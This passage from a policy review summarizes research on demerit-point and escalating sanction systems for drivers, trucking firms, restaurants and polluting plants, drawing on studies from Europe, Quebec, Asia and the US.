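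The pattern in Spain was different. The number of speeding offenders fell by 41 percent and drunk drivers by 30 percent, while the number who ignored traffic signals fell by 14 percent. The penalty in Spain was up to six points for speeding and drunk driving but only three for not wearing a seat belt, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different data, as the Spanish one counted only offenses that police found at crashes.

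### Whether the effect lasts

The 2012 worldwide meta-analysis by Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño found that points systems typically cut accidents, injuries and deaths by 15 to 20 percent at first, but the effect faded in under 18 months. The usual explanation is that drivers overestimate the risk of losing their license when a system is new, then learn that they are rarely caught.

Figures from Quebec suggest that the threat of losing a license is remote for most drivers, and that they can learn this from experience. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average driver there had about 0.17 recorded violations a year, and that it took about six within two years to lose a license. If violations came at random at that rate, an average driver would have about one chance in 650,000 of losing the license in any two-year period. Quebec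 still revoked between 11,000 and 30,000 licenses a year in the 2000s, because some drivers offend far more often than average.

Spain is a partial exception, because the effect there was at least as large in the second year as in the first. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues reported in the version they published in 2021 that it grew over time, with 14 percent fewer deaths. But from December 2007 Spain also treated drunk driving, serious speeding and driving without a license as crimes, which may explain some of the later effect, though not the early effect.

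In 2016, Italy introduced long prison terms for drivers who kill or seriously injure someone. Bruzzone and colleagues found that deaths fell by about one a day, less than half the effect of points, and that injuries did not fall significantly. They suggest that drivers respond more to a mild penalty they can easily incur than to a severe one they never expect to face. However, deaths had already roughly halved since 2003, so there were fewer left to prevent.

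### Drivers close to the limit

If the threat is remote for most drivers, it should matter most to those with many points. This is hard to test because drivers with many points are also worse drivers. Pinquet and colleagues followed about 40,000 Quebec license holders and found that the risk of a new violation rose with the number of points held, but only up to seven. A driver with seven points was 2.65 times as likely to offend as one with none. After another two-point offense, the same driver became 19 percent less likely to offend. Since a worse record should predict worse driving, the true deterrent effect is probably larger than 19 percent.

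Accidents gave weaker evidence, as accident risk kept rising until ten points. Pinquet and colleagues could not separate accidents the driver had caused from the rest, which may have made the result less clear. They also suggest that drivers near the limit may pay more attention to radar without otherwise driving more safely. Only 1.4 percent of drivers were beyond seven points, so even a strong effect on them would do little to reduce the province's accident rate.

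*Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety* (Chandler, 2012) uses records for almost 3 million Quebec drivers and avoids comparing good drivers with bad ones. Points in Quebec expire exactly two years after the conviction, so two drivers with ten points each may be alike until an old entry expires and one of them loses three points. The table shows how many drivers in each group committed a violation in the following two months.

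| Points held before | No points expired | Three points expired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| 14 | 5.9% | 10.7% |

Drivers with 14 points, who were one offense away from losing their license, offended 80 percent more often once three points had lapsed. The effect appeared only between nine and 14 points. Among drivers with three to six points, the relationship was slightly reversed. Chandler attributes this to gaps in the data, since some drivers in the comparison group may not have been driving two years earlier.

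Sagberg and Ingebrigtsen (2017), in *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations*, used Norway's register to study all ordinary drivers who began a three-year period without points. Drivers who collected more points in one year also collected more in the next, up to four points. Above four, the number of new points fell. In Denmark, Abay (2018), in *How Effective Are Non-monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?*, found that drivers with at least one point cut their offenses by 9 to 34 percent, with larger reductions among those who had more points.

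Some of this effect may come from the warning letters. Quebec's public insurer writes to drivers once they pass seven points, and Norway sends its warning at four. In both places, offending starts to fall at about the point where the letter arrives. Norwegian drivers at that point are also one or two offenses from losing their license, so that threat alone could explain the drop. In Quebec, a driver with eight points was usually still two or three offenses from the limit, so the letter seems a more likely cause. If so, a regulator could get part of the benefit just by telling people what is on their record.

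Norway also provides evidence on crashes, not only violations. In *Evaluation of Norway's driver demerit point system*, Sagberg, Ingebrigtsen and Sundfør (2016) report that new drivers' crash risk fell more than that of other drivers after the country doubled the points for new drivers in 2011. They call the doubling a possible explanation. Another is a separate plan to reduce accidents among young people, which Norway adopted in 2012. Larsen reports that road deaths among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 71 in 2010 to 16 in 2022, a decline that points alone could not explain.

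### What a suspension adds

These results all concern the threat of losing a license, whereas *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) measures the effect of losing one. German law provides for a one-month suspension when a driver exceeds the speed limit by at least 26 km/h twice within a year. The year starts only when the penalty for the first offense becomes legally final, typically about two months after the offense, so few drivers know exactly when it ends. A driver who speeds again on day 365 will probably lose the license, while one who does so on day 366 will probably keep it but receive the same fine and points.

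Gehrsitz compared 31,400 drivers on the two sides of this line. About three quarters of those inside the year lost their license for a month, compared with 1.7 percent of those outside it. Drivers were no more likely to speed just after the year ended than just before, which suggests that they were not timing their offenses. A suspension cut the chance of another recorded offense within the next year by about 5 percentage points, or about a fifth of the 25 percent average. Gehrsitz followed the suspended drivers for 13 months instead of 12 to avoid counting the month off the road as good behavior.

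Among about 2 million German offenders, those who had lost their license were more likely to offend again than those who had not, because authorities suspend the drivers who commit the worst offenses. Without the cutoff, a researcher comparing the two groups would have wrongly concluded that suspensions increase reoffending.

The suspended drivers faced no heavier penalty for their next offense than the others, so Becker's model predicts no effect. Gehrsitz concludes that the experience of a month without a car changed their behavior. The effect held for periods from six to 15 months, and for other offenses as well as speeding. Men responded strongly and women did not respond, although the result for women is less certain because there were fewer of them. As in the other studies of individual drivers, the data include only offenses that the authorities detected. German speed cameras photograph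 the driver as well as the license plate, which makes it harder to blame someone else for an offense, but suspended drivers could still have learned where the cameras were.

### Keeping points off a license

Drivers' methods of avoiding points are well known, but it is much harder to establish how common they are. A driver with many points who causes a crash has more to lose by staying at the scene. In Italy, the share of accidents that were hit-and-runs rose from 0.4 percent in 2001 to 0.9 percent in 2016, according to Bruzzone and colleagues. This is consistent with drivers fleeing to avoid points, but there were several other changes in the law over those 15 years, including heavier penalties for drunk driving, which give drivers another reason to flee. Accidents also became less common, so part of the increase may reflect a fall in other kinds of accident.

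Suspended drivers can also keep driving, and police may not have the records they need to catch them. The early Norwegian evaluation *Evaluering av prikkbelastning av forerkort* found that 122 drivers had reached eight points by the end of August, but only 20 percent of them had lost their license, the heaviest penalty in the system. Officers had trouble checking the register from their patrol cars, and offenses took time to reach it.

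Drivers can also avoid points by having someone else accept them. When a camera photographs only the license plate, the authorities have to ask the owner who was driving. A spouse with a clean license can accept three points with little consequence, while the real driver avoids a suspension. In the best-known case, the British government minister Chris Huhne resigned in 2012 and went to prison in 2013 because his wife had accepted his speeding points ten years earlier. In Germany, websites have arranged for strangers to accept points for a fee. Prosecutors found it difficult to punish this under existing law, and in 2025 the German government set out to ban organized points trading.

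Italy's original rules took points from a vehicle's owner if nobody named the driver. The Constitutional Court struck this down in 2005 because the owner might not have been driving. Owners who do not name a driver now pay an additional fine, which starts at roughly €300. For a driver close to suspension, that may be a cheap way to keep the offense off their record. It may be even cheaper for a company, which has no driving license to lose and can pay the fine for a valued employee.

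A successful swap is hard to count because the register shows an ordinary offense by somebody else. Swapping also complicates the Quebec results. Chandler argues that if drivers near the limit let a spouse drive instead, the roads are still safer. That is true if the spouse really drives. If the spouse only accepts the ticket, the driver's record improves just as much, but the driving does not. Swapping is much harder when police stop a car and check the driver's license than when a camera sends a letter, so the problem should grow as countries replace patrols with cameras.

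### Scoring trucking companies

Truck drivers have licenses too, but the company makes many of the decisions that affect safety, such as those on schedules, maintenance and hiring. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) therefore keeps a record for each company. Since 2010 its Safety Measurement System has scored companies every month on the violations that inspectors find at roadside stops and on crashes that police report. It scores seven areas separately, including unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and compliance with the limits on drivers' working hours.

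Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10, with 2 added if the inspector orders the driver or the truck off the road. This is multiplied by a time weight: 3 for the past six months, 2 for the six months before that, and 1 for the second year. After 24 months the violation no longer counts. For working hours, the score is

score = sum of (severity × time weight) ÷ sum of the time weights of all inspections

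Suppose inspectors stopped a company's drivers four times. Two inspections found nothing, one found an out-of-date logbook, and one found a driver who had been at the wheel too long.

| Inspection | Severity | Time weight now | Time weight five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months ago | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 months ago | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 months ago | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 months ago | 7 + 2 | 1 | 0 |
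| Score | | 24 ÷ 7 = 3.4 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |

The company's safety score falls by more than a quarter in five months even though the company has done nothing. Clean inspections also lower the score, so companies complain when an officer lets a truck go without writing up the inspection.

The FMCSA then ranks each company against others with a similar number of inspections, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most trucking companies attract attention above 65 for unsafe driving, working hours and crashes, and above 80 in the other areas. A high ranking brings no penalty by itself, but it leads to warning letters, more roadside inspections and possibly an investigation, which can end in fines or an order to stop operating. In this respect the system resembles OSHA's inspection list and the bad group in Harrington's model. Because the ranking is relative, a fairly stable share of companies will always be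 above the threshold, even if the whole industry becomes safer. The number of companies above it therefore cannot show that the system works.

Whether the scores identify dangerous companies has long been disputed. The FMCSA's own tests found that companies above the thresholds went on to have more crashes than others. GAO concluded in 2014 that most of the rules were violated too rarely to be linked to crash risk, and that most companies had too few inspections for a reliable score. The shortage of inspections is a serious problem because most trucking companies are very small. If inspectors have checked a company's trucks only four times, one bad inspection can move it from one end of the ranking to the other. GAO wanted the FMCSA to score only companies with more data, but the agency was reluctant to leave so many small ones unscored.

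In 2015 Congress removed the rankings of freight companies from public view and asked the National Academies of Sciences to review the method. The review, published in 2017, found the general approach reasonable but recommended a statistical model that estimates each company's underlying safety from all of its violations. The FMCSA tested such a model and decided against it, partly because companies would have found it hard to understand.

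Instead, the agency announced a simpler revision in November 2024 and opened a website where companies could preview their results. The revision reduces the ten severity weights to two and counts similar violations as one, so a company no longer collects extra points when an inspector records the same defect under several headings. A company with no violation in an area during the past 12 months gets no ranking there, which considerably shortens the system's memory for companies that improve.

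Companies also dispute individual entries through an online system, but a request for correction usually goes back to the state whose officer made the entry. In 2025 the FMCSA proposed requirements to keep the officer who recorded a violation from being the only judge of the complaint. Since 2014, a violation comes off the record if a court dismisses the related citation. Crashes are more contentious because the score counts them regardless of fault. A company can now ask the agency to rule that a crash was not preventable, for example when another vehicle hit a parked truck, and to leave it out of the score.

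Inspectors and police write most of this record, so a company has few chances to hide violations in it. But it can abandon the record by closing and registering again under a new name. GAO reported in 2012 that 1,136 new applicants in 2010 showed signs of being such "chameleon" carriers, up from 759 in 2005. Of the applicants with these signs, 18 percent were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new companies. Not all of them were old firms under new names, but the difference suggests that the lost records contained useful information.

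Trucking companies did control one part of the record, the drivers' logbooks, which showed how long each driver had been working. From December 2017 most trucks had to carry electronic devices that record driving time automatically. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, found that violations of the working-hours rules fell sharply, especially among small companies, but crashes did not. Drivers for small companies also committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding, apparently to make up for the hours they could no longer hide.

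## How demerit points and grades work in restaurants

Truck drivers used to write their own logbooks, but a health inspector writes a restaurant's hygiene record, so the owner has little chance to leave out a violation. The record depends on what the inspector notices and decides to write down, and in many cities those decisions can lead to a poor letter grade in the window, a forced closure or the loss of the license.

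### Singapore's points and new grades

When a food stall in Singapore settles out of court, the Singapore Food Agency fines it S$300 for a major offense and S$400 for a serious one, regardless of the stall's history. The stall's record affects only its license. A stall closes for two weeks after its first 12 points and for four weeks if it collects another 12 within 12 months, and it loses its license after a third 12. After a suspension, the food handlers must also retake and pass a food safety course, so any later improvement could come from the training rather than the penalty.

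Companies that run a whole coffee shop or food court face shorter closures of one, two and then three days. But every stall inside has to close, including those with clean records. This presumably gives stallholders a reason to complain to the operator about dirty common areas before an inspector finds them.

In April 2014, the agency abolished the two-point category and gave riskier offenses more points and administrative ones fewer or none, according to the Singapore Food Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. All of an operator's points lapse after 12 months without a new one. Some of the point values are still debatable, since employing an unregistered assistant carries six points, the same as a pest infestation.

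Singapore's parliament passed a broad new food safety law in January 2025, to take effect in stages, but the steps for suspending a stall were still the same in October 2026. The grading system, however, changed that year. The Singapore Food Agency had graded establishments from A to D on an annual snapshot. Since January 19, 2026, about 45,000 establishments have received a grade based on their past record, according to the agency's *New Safety Assurance for Food Establishment (SAFE) Framework to strengthen food safety* (2026). A suspension under the points system, or a court conviction for a food safety offense, drops an establishment to C at once. It then needs at least a year without such a lapse for a B and more than three years for an A, although larger kitchens can get an A sooner by adopting a certified safety system. Establishments with poor records also get more inspections, much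 like the bad group in Harrington's model.

The new grade makes the penalty for reaching twelve points much harsher. A stall with eight points from two offenses keeps its A, and customers who look up the grade can't see those offenses. One more major offense closes the stall for two weeks and takes away its A for over three years. Losing the A may matter less than it seems, because establishments no longer have to display the grade prominently, and customers have to scan a code on the license or search the agency's website to find it. The agency expected fewer than 1 percent of establishments to start at C, according to Batam News Asia's *Food Safety Oversight Singapore Introduces Long Term Grading System for Food Establishments* (2026). Whether a small stall that has never had a major lapse gets an A or a B depends only on its age.

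The Singapore Food Agency's *Understanding the Safety Assurance for Food Establishments framework* also shows what an owner could gain from a new license. A stall's track record starts when the agency issues the license or on the day after the last major lapse, so a suspended stall waits as long for a B or an A as a new one does. But in the first year the suspended stall displays a C instead of "NEW," and it is already one step closer to losing its license.

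The agency's description explains how the points system is meant to motivate businesses but gives no figures on whether offenses or illness fell. The 2014 revision would make a good test because it raised the points for some offenses and lowered them for others on the same day, while the suspension periods stayed the same. If points deter, the offenses that gained points should have become rarer relative to the others, as happened with driving offenses in Spain.

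### Hong Kong's failed reform

Hong Kong's system has the same three steps, with shorter closures and an added penalty for repeating the same offense. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Demerit Points System against licensed food premises* (2017) sets out the rules in the right-hand column.

| | Singapore food stalls | Hong Kong food premises |
|---|---|---|
| Points per offense | 0, 4 or 6 | 5, 10 or 15 |
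| Same offense again within 12 months | Same points | Double, then triple |
| Threshold | 12 points in 12 months | 15 points in 12 months |
| First time | Closed for 2 weeks | Closed for 7 days |
| Second time | Closed for 4 weeks | Closed for 14 days |
| Third time | Loses license | Loses license |

The government tried to change this in 2006. A committee formed during the SARS epidemic of 2003 had recommended closing a restaurant for 21 days the first time it reached the limit and canceling its license the second time. The government's plan, in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Demerit Points System for Licensed Food Premises* (2006), adopted both ideas and added a three-point category for small matters. It also dropped the doubling and tripling, because a restaurant that committed a minor offense twice received the same sanction as one that committed a serious offense and a minor one.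 Of 121 offenses, 51 would gain points and nine would lose them, according to Kwan (2006), *Demerit Points System for Licensed Food Premises*, a letter from the government to the legislature.

The plan was more lenient than the existing rules in at least one respect. Under those rules, points double for a second conviction within a year, so two convictions for a dirty kitchen bring 5 and then 10 points, enough to close the restaurant. The plan had no doubling, so closure would have taken a third conviction, but it would have lasted three times as long.

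The catering trade objected strongly. Tommy Cheung, a legislator who also chaired an industry association, asked, "What benefits do food premises gain from poisoning their customers?", as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Eatery demerit system irks lawmakers*. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2006) records other objections, including that restaurants would still owe rent during a closure. One owner thought a 21-day closure would ruin a restaurant's reputation and effectively shut it for good. Others argued that rats came in from outside, sometimes from public markets run by the hygiene department itself, and that the rule on spittoons was out of date. Several wanted education or retraining instead of points. Officials replied that food poisoning cases had risen from 821 in 2004 to 975 in 2005, that courts convicted owners over rats only if they knowingly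 allowed them, and that a task force would review the plan with the trade.

The government does not seem to have adopted the main proposals. In 2017 closures still lasted 7 and 14 days, and repeat offenses still counted double. Neglected spittoons still carried five points, despite the trade's objections. Knowingly allowing rats also carried five points, though the 2006 plan would have raised that to ten.

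### Evidence from Hong Kong

The government has argued that the existing system works. The Advisory Council on Food and Environmental Hygiene's *Demerit Points System for Licensed Food Premises* (2017), written by officials, reports that license suspensions fell from 236 in 2012 to 107 in 2016. Food poisoning outbreaks at licensed premises fell from 269 to 113 over the same period, which the officials took as confirmation.

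There are good reasons to doubt this. The paper has no comparison group, and it begins with an unusually bad year. Suspensions had been 145 in 2011, so the fall from that year was 26 percent, not 55. More importantly, most of the suspensions were for putting tables outside the licensed area, and the officials credited the drop to squads that patrolled the worst streets for illegal seating. Illegal seating does not cause food poisoning, so it is hard to see how less of it could explain fewer outbreaks. Later prosecutions had the same emphasis. Of 3,129 prosecutions of licensed premises in 2020, only 329 were for unhygienic conditions, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Enforcement Standards of Food and Environmental Hygiene Department Against Non-compliant Restaurants*. Another 1,222 were for blocking walkways, which carries no points.

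The closest thing to an independent evaluation is the Hong Kong Audit Commission's *Regulatory control of food premises* (2023), which examined whether the department applied its own rules. The auditors found that the points system forgets more than it seems to. After each suspension, the count for an offense starts afresh. They compared two shops that had each committed one offense four times in about a year:

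| | Shop A: washing utensils outdoors | Shop B: illegal extension |
|---|---|---|
| First offense | 5 | 10 |
| Second offense | 10 (doubled) | 20 (doubled) |
| | Closed for 7 days | Closed for 7 days |
| Third offense | 5 (count restarts) | 10 (count restarts) |
| Fourth offense | 10 (doubled) | 20 (doubled) |
| | Closed for 14 days | Closed for 14 days |
| Total points | 30 | 60 |

Shop B collected twice as many points but received the same sanctions. Two convictions for the same offense are always enough for a suspension, so the tripling of points that officials had cited to legislators as a deterrent rarely applies.

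The department also kept its records badly. It had no central register of points, and staff in district offices entered them by hand on sheets in each case file. The auditors checked six restaurants whose past convictions should have raised their risk scores, and staff had ignored the convictions in all six. As a result, three of the restaurants were in too low a risk class and got too few inspections. Six is a small sample, but a sanction with memory cannot work if the regulator doesn't count past convictions. The department's two databases also differed by 8 to 26 percent on how many licenses it had suspended or canceled between 2018 and 2022, and its published figures left out the missing cases.

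Appeals can delay a penalty. The department planned to close one restaurant for seven days in December 2019, after two convictions for running a type of food business that its license did not cover. The licensee lost two appeals, and the closure took place a year late, partly because of the pandemic. By the final ruling, the licensee had committed the same offense nine more times. The government once proposed removing one level of appeal but dropped the idea after the trade objected.

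Even without delays, a determined offender can take a long time to reach the last step. A restaurant in Fanling was convicted six times of illegally extending its business area between May 2024 and March 2026. According to the Food and Environmental Hygiene Department's *FEHD cancels licence of restaurant in Fanling* (2026), it paid HK$24,300 in fines and closed for seven days and later for 14 before losing its license in June 2026. The extra tables presumably earned more than the fines and closures cost. In another case, the Food and Environmental Hygiene Department (2025) registered 80 points against a licensee and ordered the 7-day and 14-day closures to run back to back, so the licensee had no chance to show that the first closure had been enough.

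Neither the government's paper nor the audit's review of the points system compares suspended restaurants with similar ones that were not suspended, so neither shows whether closing a restaurant for a week makes its kitchen cleaner.

### Letter grades in Los Angeles and New York

American cities rely more on publicity than on suspension. Los Angeles County began posting letter grades in restaurant windows in January 1998, weeks after a hidden-camera television report showed filthy kitchens. A score of 90 to 100 earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. The grade reflects the latest inspection, so it has almost no memory, and a restaurant can recover as soon as an inspector scores it higher.

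Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used differences in when cities within the county made posting grade cards compulsory. They found that hygiene scores rose after the cards were introduced and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Restaurants with an A earned more than before, while those with a C did not.

New York City began posting restaurant grades in July 2010. Lower scores are better, with 0 to 13 points earning an A, 14 to 27 a B and 28 or more a C. If a restaurant misses an A at its first inspection, the city inspects it again, usually within weeks, before issuing a grade. The city also inspects restaurants with worse scores more often, which gives the system some memory. *Impact of a Letter-Grade Program on Restaurant Sanitary Conditions and Diner Behavior in New York City* (Melissa Wong and colleagues, 2015) analyzed inspections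 of 43,448 restaurants from 2007 to 2013. Restaurants were 35 percent more likely to score in the A range on an unannounced inspection three years after grading began than three years before it began. They were also more likely to be free of pests and to have a certified kitchen manager on site.

This is encouraging, and Wong and colleagues looked at unannounced inspections, so the second chance did not inflate the result. But most of them worked for the health department that ran the program, and they had no comparison city. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, was much less favorable. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted its score at the next. If so, any penalty that adds up several scores will fall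 partly on restaurants that were merely unlucky. Ho also argued that the extra inspections to settle grades took inspectors away from more dangerous restaurants.

These studies mostly show what happens when customers can see a score. They provide less evidence on specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the restaurant that receives it, as opposed to general deterrence, which comes from the threat of a penalty. *Disclosure Policies in Inspection Programs* (Makofske, 2020) described the role of specific deterrence in such programs as unexamined. Makofske studied the question in Las Vegas, where grading is closer to a sanction with memory than it is in Los Angeles, because Las Vegas inspectors also lower a restaurant's grade if it repeats a serious violation at its next inspection.

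### When the inspector bends the record

Under the Los Angeles rules, an inspector can turn an 89 into a 90 by leaving out one minor violation. In Jin and Leslie's data, scores cluster at 90 once the grades mattered. New York's published scores have a similar cluster at 13, with far fewer restaurants at 14. Some of this may be honest effort by owners who fix just enough to reach the cutoff, but owners cannot control their scores that precisely, so inspectors are probably rounding in their favor.

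How much inspectors' generosity near the cutoff affects a study depends on what the study measures. Suppose 5 percent of restaurants deserve an 88 or 89 and inspectors lift all of them to 90. The average score rises by less than a tenth of a point, but the share of restaurants with an A rises by five percentage points. The New York result concerns the share in the A range, so this generosity could distort it more than it would an average score. Bunching also rules out a regression discontinuity design at the A cutoff, because inspectors have favored some of the restaurants just above it.

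A restaurant's record also depends on whether the inspector has been there before. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector in Florida reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness. Jin and Lee think that inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a kitchen. Friendship with the owner could produce the same pattern, but it isn't needed to explain the results. The study is about repeat visits by inspectors and does not test whether heavier penalties deter repeat offenders. It does show that records can easily mislead, since recorded violations would fall by roughly 12 to 15 percent if a district stopped rotating its inspectors, even if kitchens got no cleaner.

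Inspectors detect more violations when they have better tools. Florida gave its inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, by Lee and Jin, used inspections from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that the devices increased detected violations by 11 percent. Under a points system, some restaurants would have closed because their inspectors had these devices.

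Inspectors also miss violations because of when they visit. The Hong Kong auditors picked ten canteens and food factories that restaurant websites described as open to diners, although their licenses did not allow it. Inspectors had completed 20 visits to them in 18 months, all on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m., without recording the problem.

Violations that inspectors miss or excuse are a different problem from underreporting by the firm. A restaurant that hides a violation knows about it and gains from hiding it, while an inspector who overlooks one may not know, and gains little beyond avoiding an argument or a second visit. A regulator can address the inspector's side without relying on the restaurant's honesty, by rotating inspectors, giving them better checklists or sending a second one to score the same kitchen without seeing the first score. But heavier sanctions make both hiding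 violations and excusing them more tempting. An inspector in Singapore who knows that another four points will close a stall for two weeks, and now keep it from getting an A for over three years, has a stronger reason to let a greasy chiller go with a warning than one whose report leads only to a fine.

Owners can still reduce the effect of a bad inspection. Los Angeles lets them pay for another inspection to improve a grade, and New York lets them contest violations before a tribunal, with a "Grade Pending" sign in the window in the meantime. Owners can also start again after losing a license. In 1997 a Hong Kong official told the city's council that seven restaurants had lost their licenses under the points system in the previous two years and that three of them were still trading, according to a transcript on HKinTexts. The city now refuses to consider a new application from the same owner,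 or the owner's representative, for the same type of license at the same address for 12 months, but that rule would not stop the owner from opening elsewhere.

### Whether fewer people fell ill

Hospital admissions are a useful check on hygiene scores only if the scores are related to illness, and the evidence on that is mixed. A 1989 study of Seattle and the surrounding county, led by Kathleen Irwin, found that restaurants with poor inspection scores were about five times as likely to have an outbreak. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Timothy Jones and colleagues, 2004) examined more than 167,000 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks had scored about the same as the others.

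For years, evidence from Los Angeles seemed to settle whether grade cards make restaurants safer. Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent after the city introduced the cards, compared with the rest of California. They also showed that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the drop, so kitchens must have improved. The result became a standard example of how publishing information can protect the public.

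In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the finding that restaurant grades in Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They used more hospital data, along with records of illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities, and the finding did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced grades, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same drop. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California could not correct for this regional regression to the mean, because the outbreak had been concentrated in the south. The higher scores in Los Angeles may still reflect cleaner kitchens,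 but there is no longer good evidence that grading kept people out of the hospital.

Some evidence from New York supports grading. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, 2018) found that after the city began grading restaurants, its salmonella infections fell by about 5 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. Laboratories and doctors report these infections, so the result does not depend on inspectors. But the study compares one city with its surroundings, as the first Los Angeles study did, so other changes in the city around 2010 could have contributed. People also catch salmonella from eggs and chicken they cook at home, so cleaner restaurants could explain only part of the fall.

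## Repeat polluters under the US Clean Air Act

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant's bad record lasts until the plant has fixed all its violations, rather than lapsing after 12 or 24 months as it would in a points system. The enforcement system works this way because a refinery may need months of work and expensive equipment to end a violation, while a restaurant can clean a dirty kitchen in an afternoon.

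*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the value of considering a firm's past violations in enforcement. It begins with the example of a Texas refinery. In 2011, during work on the plant, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other organic compounds, and regulators classed the refinery as a high priority violator. In 2012 it had a small release similar to ones from before the leak, but the fine was twice as large. The refinery left high priority violator status in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

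### Three statuses

The EPA sets the policy, but state agencies do most of the enforcement. A plant in compliance becomes a violator when an inspector finds a violation or the plant reports one itself. Serious or repeated violations make it a high priority violator. From 2007 to 2013, some criteria for this status were clear-cut, such as failing to get a required permit. Others depended on the plant's history and an official's judgment, such as "violation by a chronic or recalcitrant violator." To lose this status, a plant has to resolve all its outstanding violations, including minor ones that would not have led to the status on their own.

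Blundell and colleagues give these averages per quarter for 2007 to 2013:

| | In compliance | Violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, including quarters with none | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a newly recorded violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

High priority violators pay 13 times as much in fines as other violators, although their pollution does only 1.7 times as much damage. Some of the difference in fines could reflect worse violations, so the table alone does not show how much comes from memory.

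### What sanctions cost a plant

The data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries. About 88 percent were never out of compliance, and only 4 percent were ever high priority violators. The records don't include the price of new equipment or how burdensome high priority violator status is for a plant, so Blundell and colleagues inferred both from what plants did.

Each quarter, a plant in violation either invests in pollution control or waits. Investing costs money now but improves the plant's chances of getting out of violation. Among high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49 percent returned to compliance, 26 percent became ordinary violators and 25 percent remained high priority violators. All those that had not invested remained high priority violators, but this is partly true by definition, because the researchers treated any exit from that status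 as proof of an investment.

If plants invest whenever doing so saves them at least $450,000 in expected fines, and otherwise wait, then an investment must cost them about as much as a $450,000 fine. Separating the cost of fines from the cost of inspections is harder because both rise as a plant's regulatory status worsens. But some EPA regions raise fines steeply for high priority violators and inspections only a little, while others do the reverse. If plants invest more readily in the regions where fines rise steeply, fines must matter more to them than inspections.

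The model sorts plants into types. For the most common type, 44 percent of plants, an investment burdens a plant as much as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as much as a $37,400 fine, and a quarter in high priority status as much as a $5,600 fine, not counting the extra fines and inspections the status brings. For the next type, 17 percent of plants, an investment is only as burdensome as a $218,300 fine, and a quarter in the status is as burdensome as a $38,500 fine. These plants also seem to benefit from inspections. A study in India found something similar, but the apparent benefit may also mean that the smaller estimates are unreliable.

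A $1 fine probably costs a plant more than $1, because it also brings legal work and bad publicity. In an earlier survey, plants that bought air pollution equipment spent an average of $1.1 million. Dividing that by $450,000 suggests that each dollar of fines costs a plant about $2.40.

At the model's discount rate of about 5 percent a year, paying a high priority violator's $8,050 every quarter forever costs about $630,000 in present value, which is more than the cost of investing. Paying an ordinary violator's $610 every quarter forever costs only about $48,000, so an ordinary violator has little reason to invest except to avoid becoming a high priority violator.

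### A two-period example

A small example in the study's online appendix shows why a regulator might want fines to depend on a plant's past. A plant has a violation in the first period and can pay to fix it, though the fix may fail. A second violation may appear in the next period. Inspectors always come and see every violation. The regulator wants the plant to invest but also wants to impose as few fines as possible, since bankruptcy law, legal caps and political opposition make large fines difficult for the EPA.

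To illustrate the appendix's algebra with numbers, suppose the investment costs 10 and works 80 percent of the time, and the chance of a new violation is 50 percent.

| When the regulator fines | Smallest fine that makes the plant invest | Expected fines for a plant that invests |
|---|---|---|
| For every open violation, in both periods | 12.5 each | 21.25 |
| Only when two violations are open at once | 25 | 2.5 |
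| Only when the plant ignored last period's violation | 10 | 0 |

Under the first rule, investing removes 0.8 violations on average, so the fine has to be 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5. The plant pays this once before it can fix the problem, then another 8.75 on average in the second period. Under the second rule, investing cuts the chance of two open violations from 50 to 10 percent, so the fine has to be 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25, and the plant has a 10 percent chance of paying it. The third rule requires the regulator to remember the earlier violation and what the plant did about it. The plant invests to avoid the fine, so the regulator never collects it.

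In the example, a plant that could hide all its violations would save 31.25 under the first rule but only 10 under the third. Memory can therefore reduce the incentive to hide violations if the regulator forgives plants that try to fix them. High priority status is less forgiving because the extra inspections and fines begin before the plant has finished its repairs.

### The simulation

Blundell and colleagues then used the estimated costs to simulate regimes the EPA has never tried. In the two middle columns below, all violators in the same region and industry and with similar potential for harm pay the same fine, and high priority status has no cost of its own.

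| Per plant and quarter | Current system | Flat fines, same total | Flat fines, same damage | High priority fines doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Chance of an inspection | 9.4% | 20.5% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
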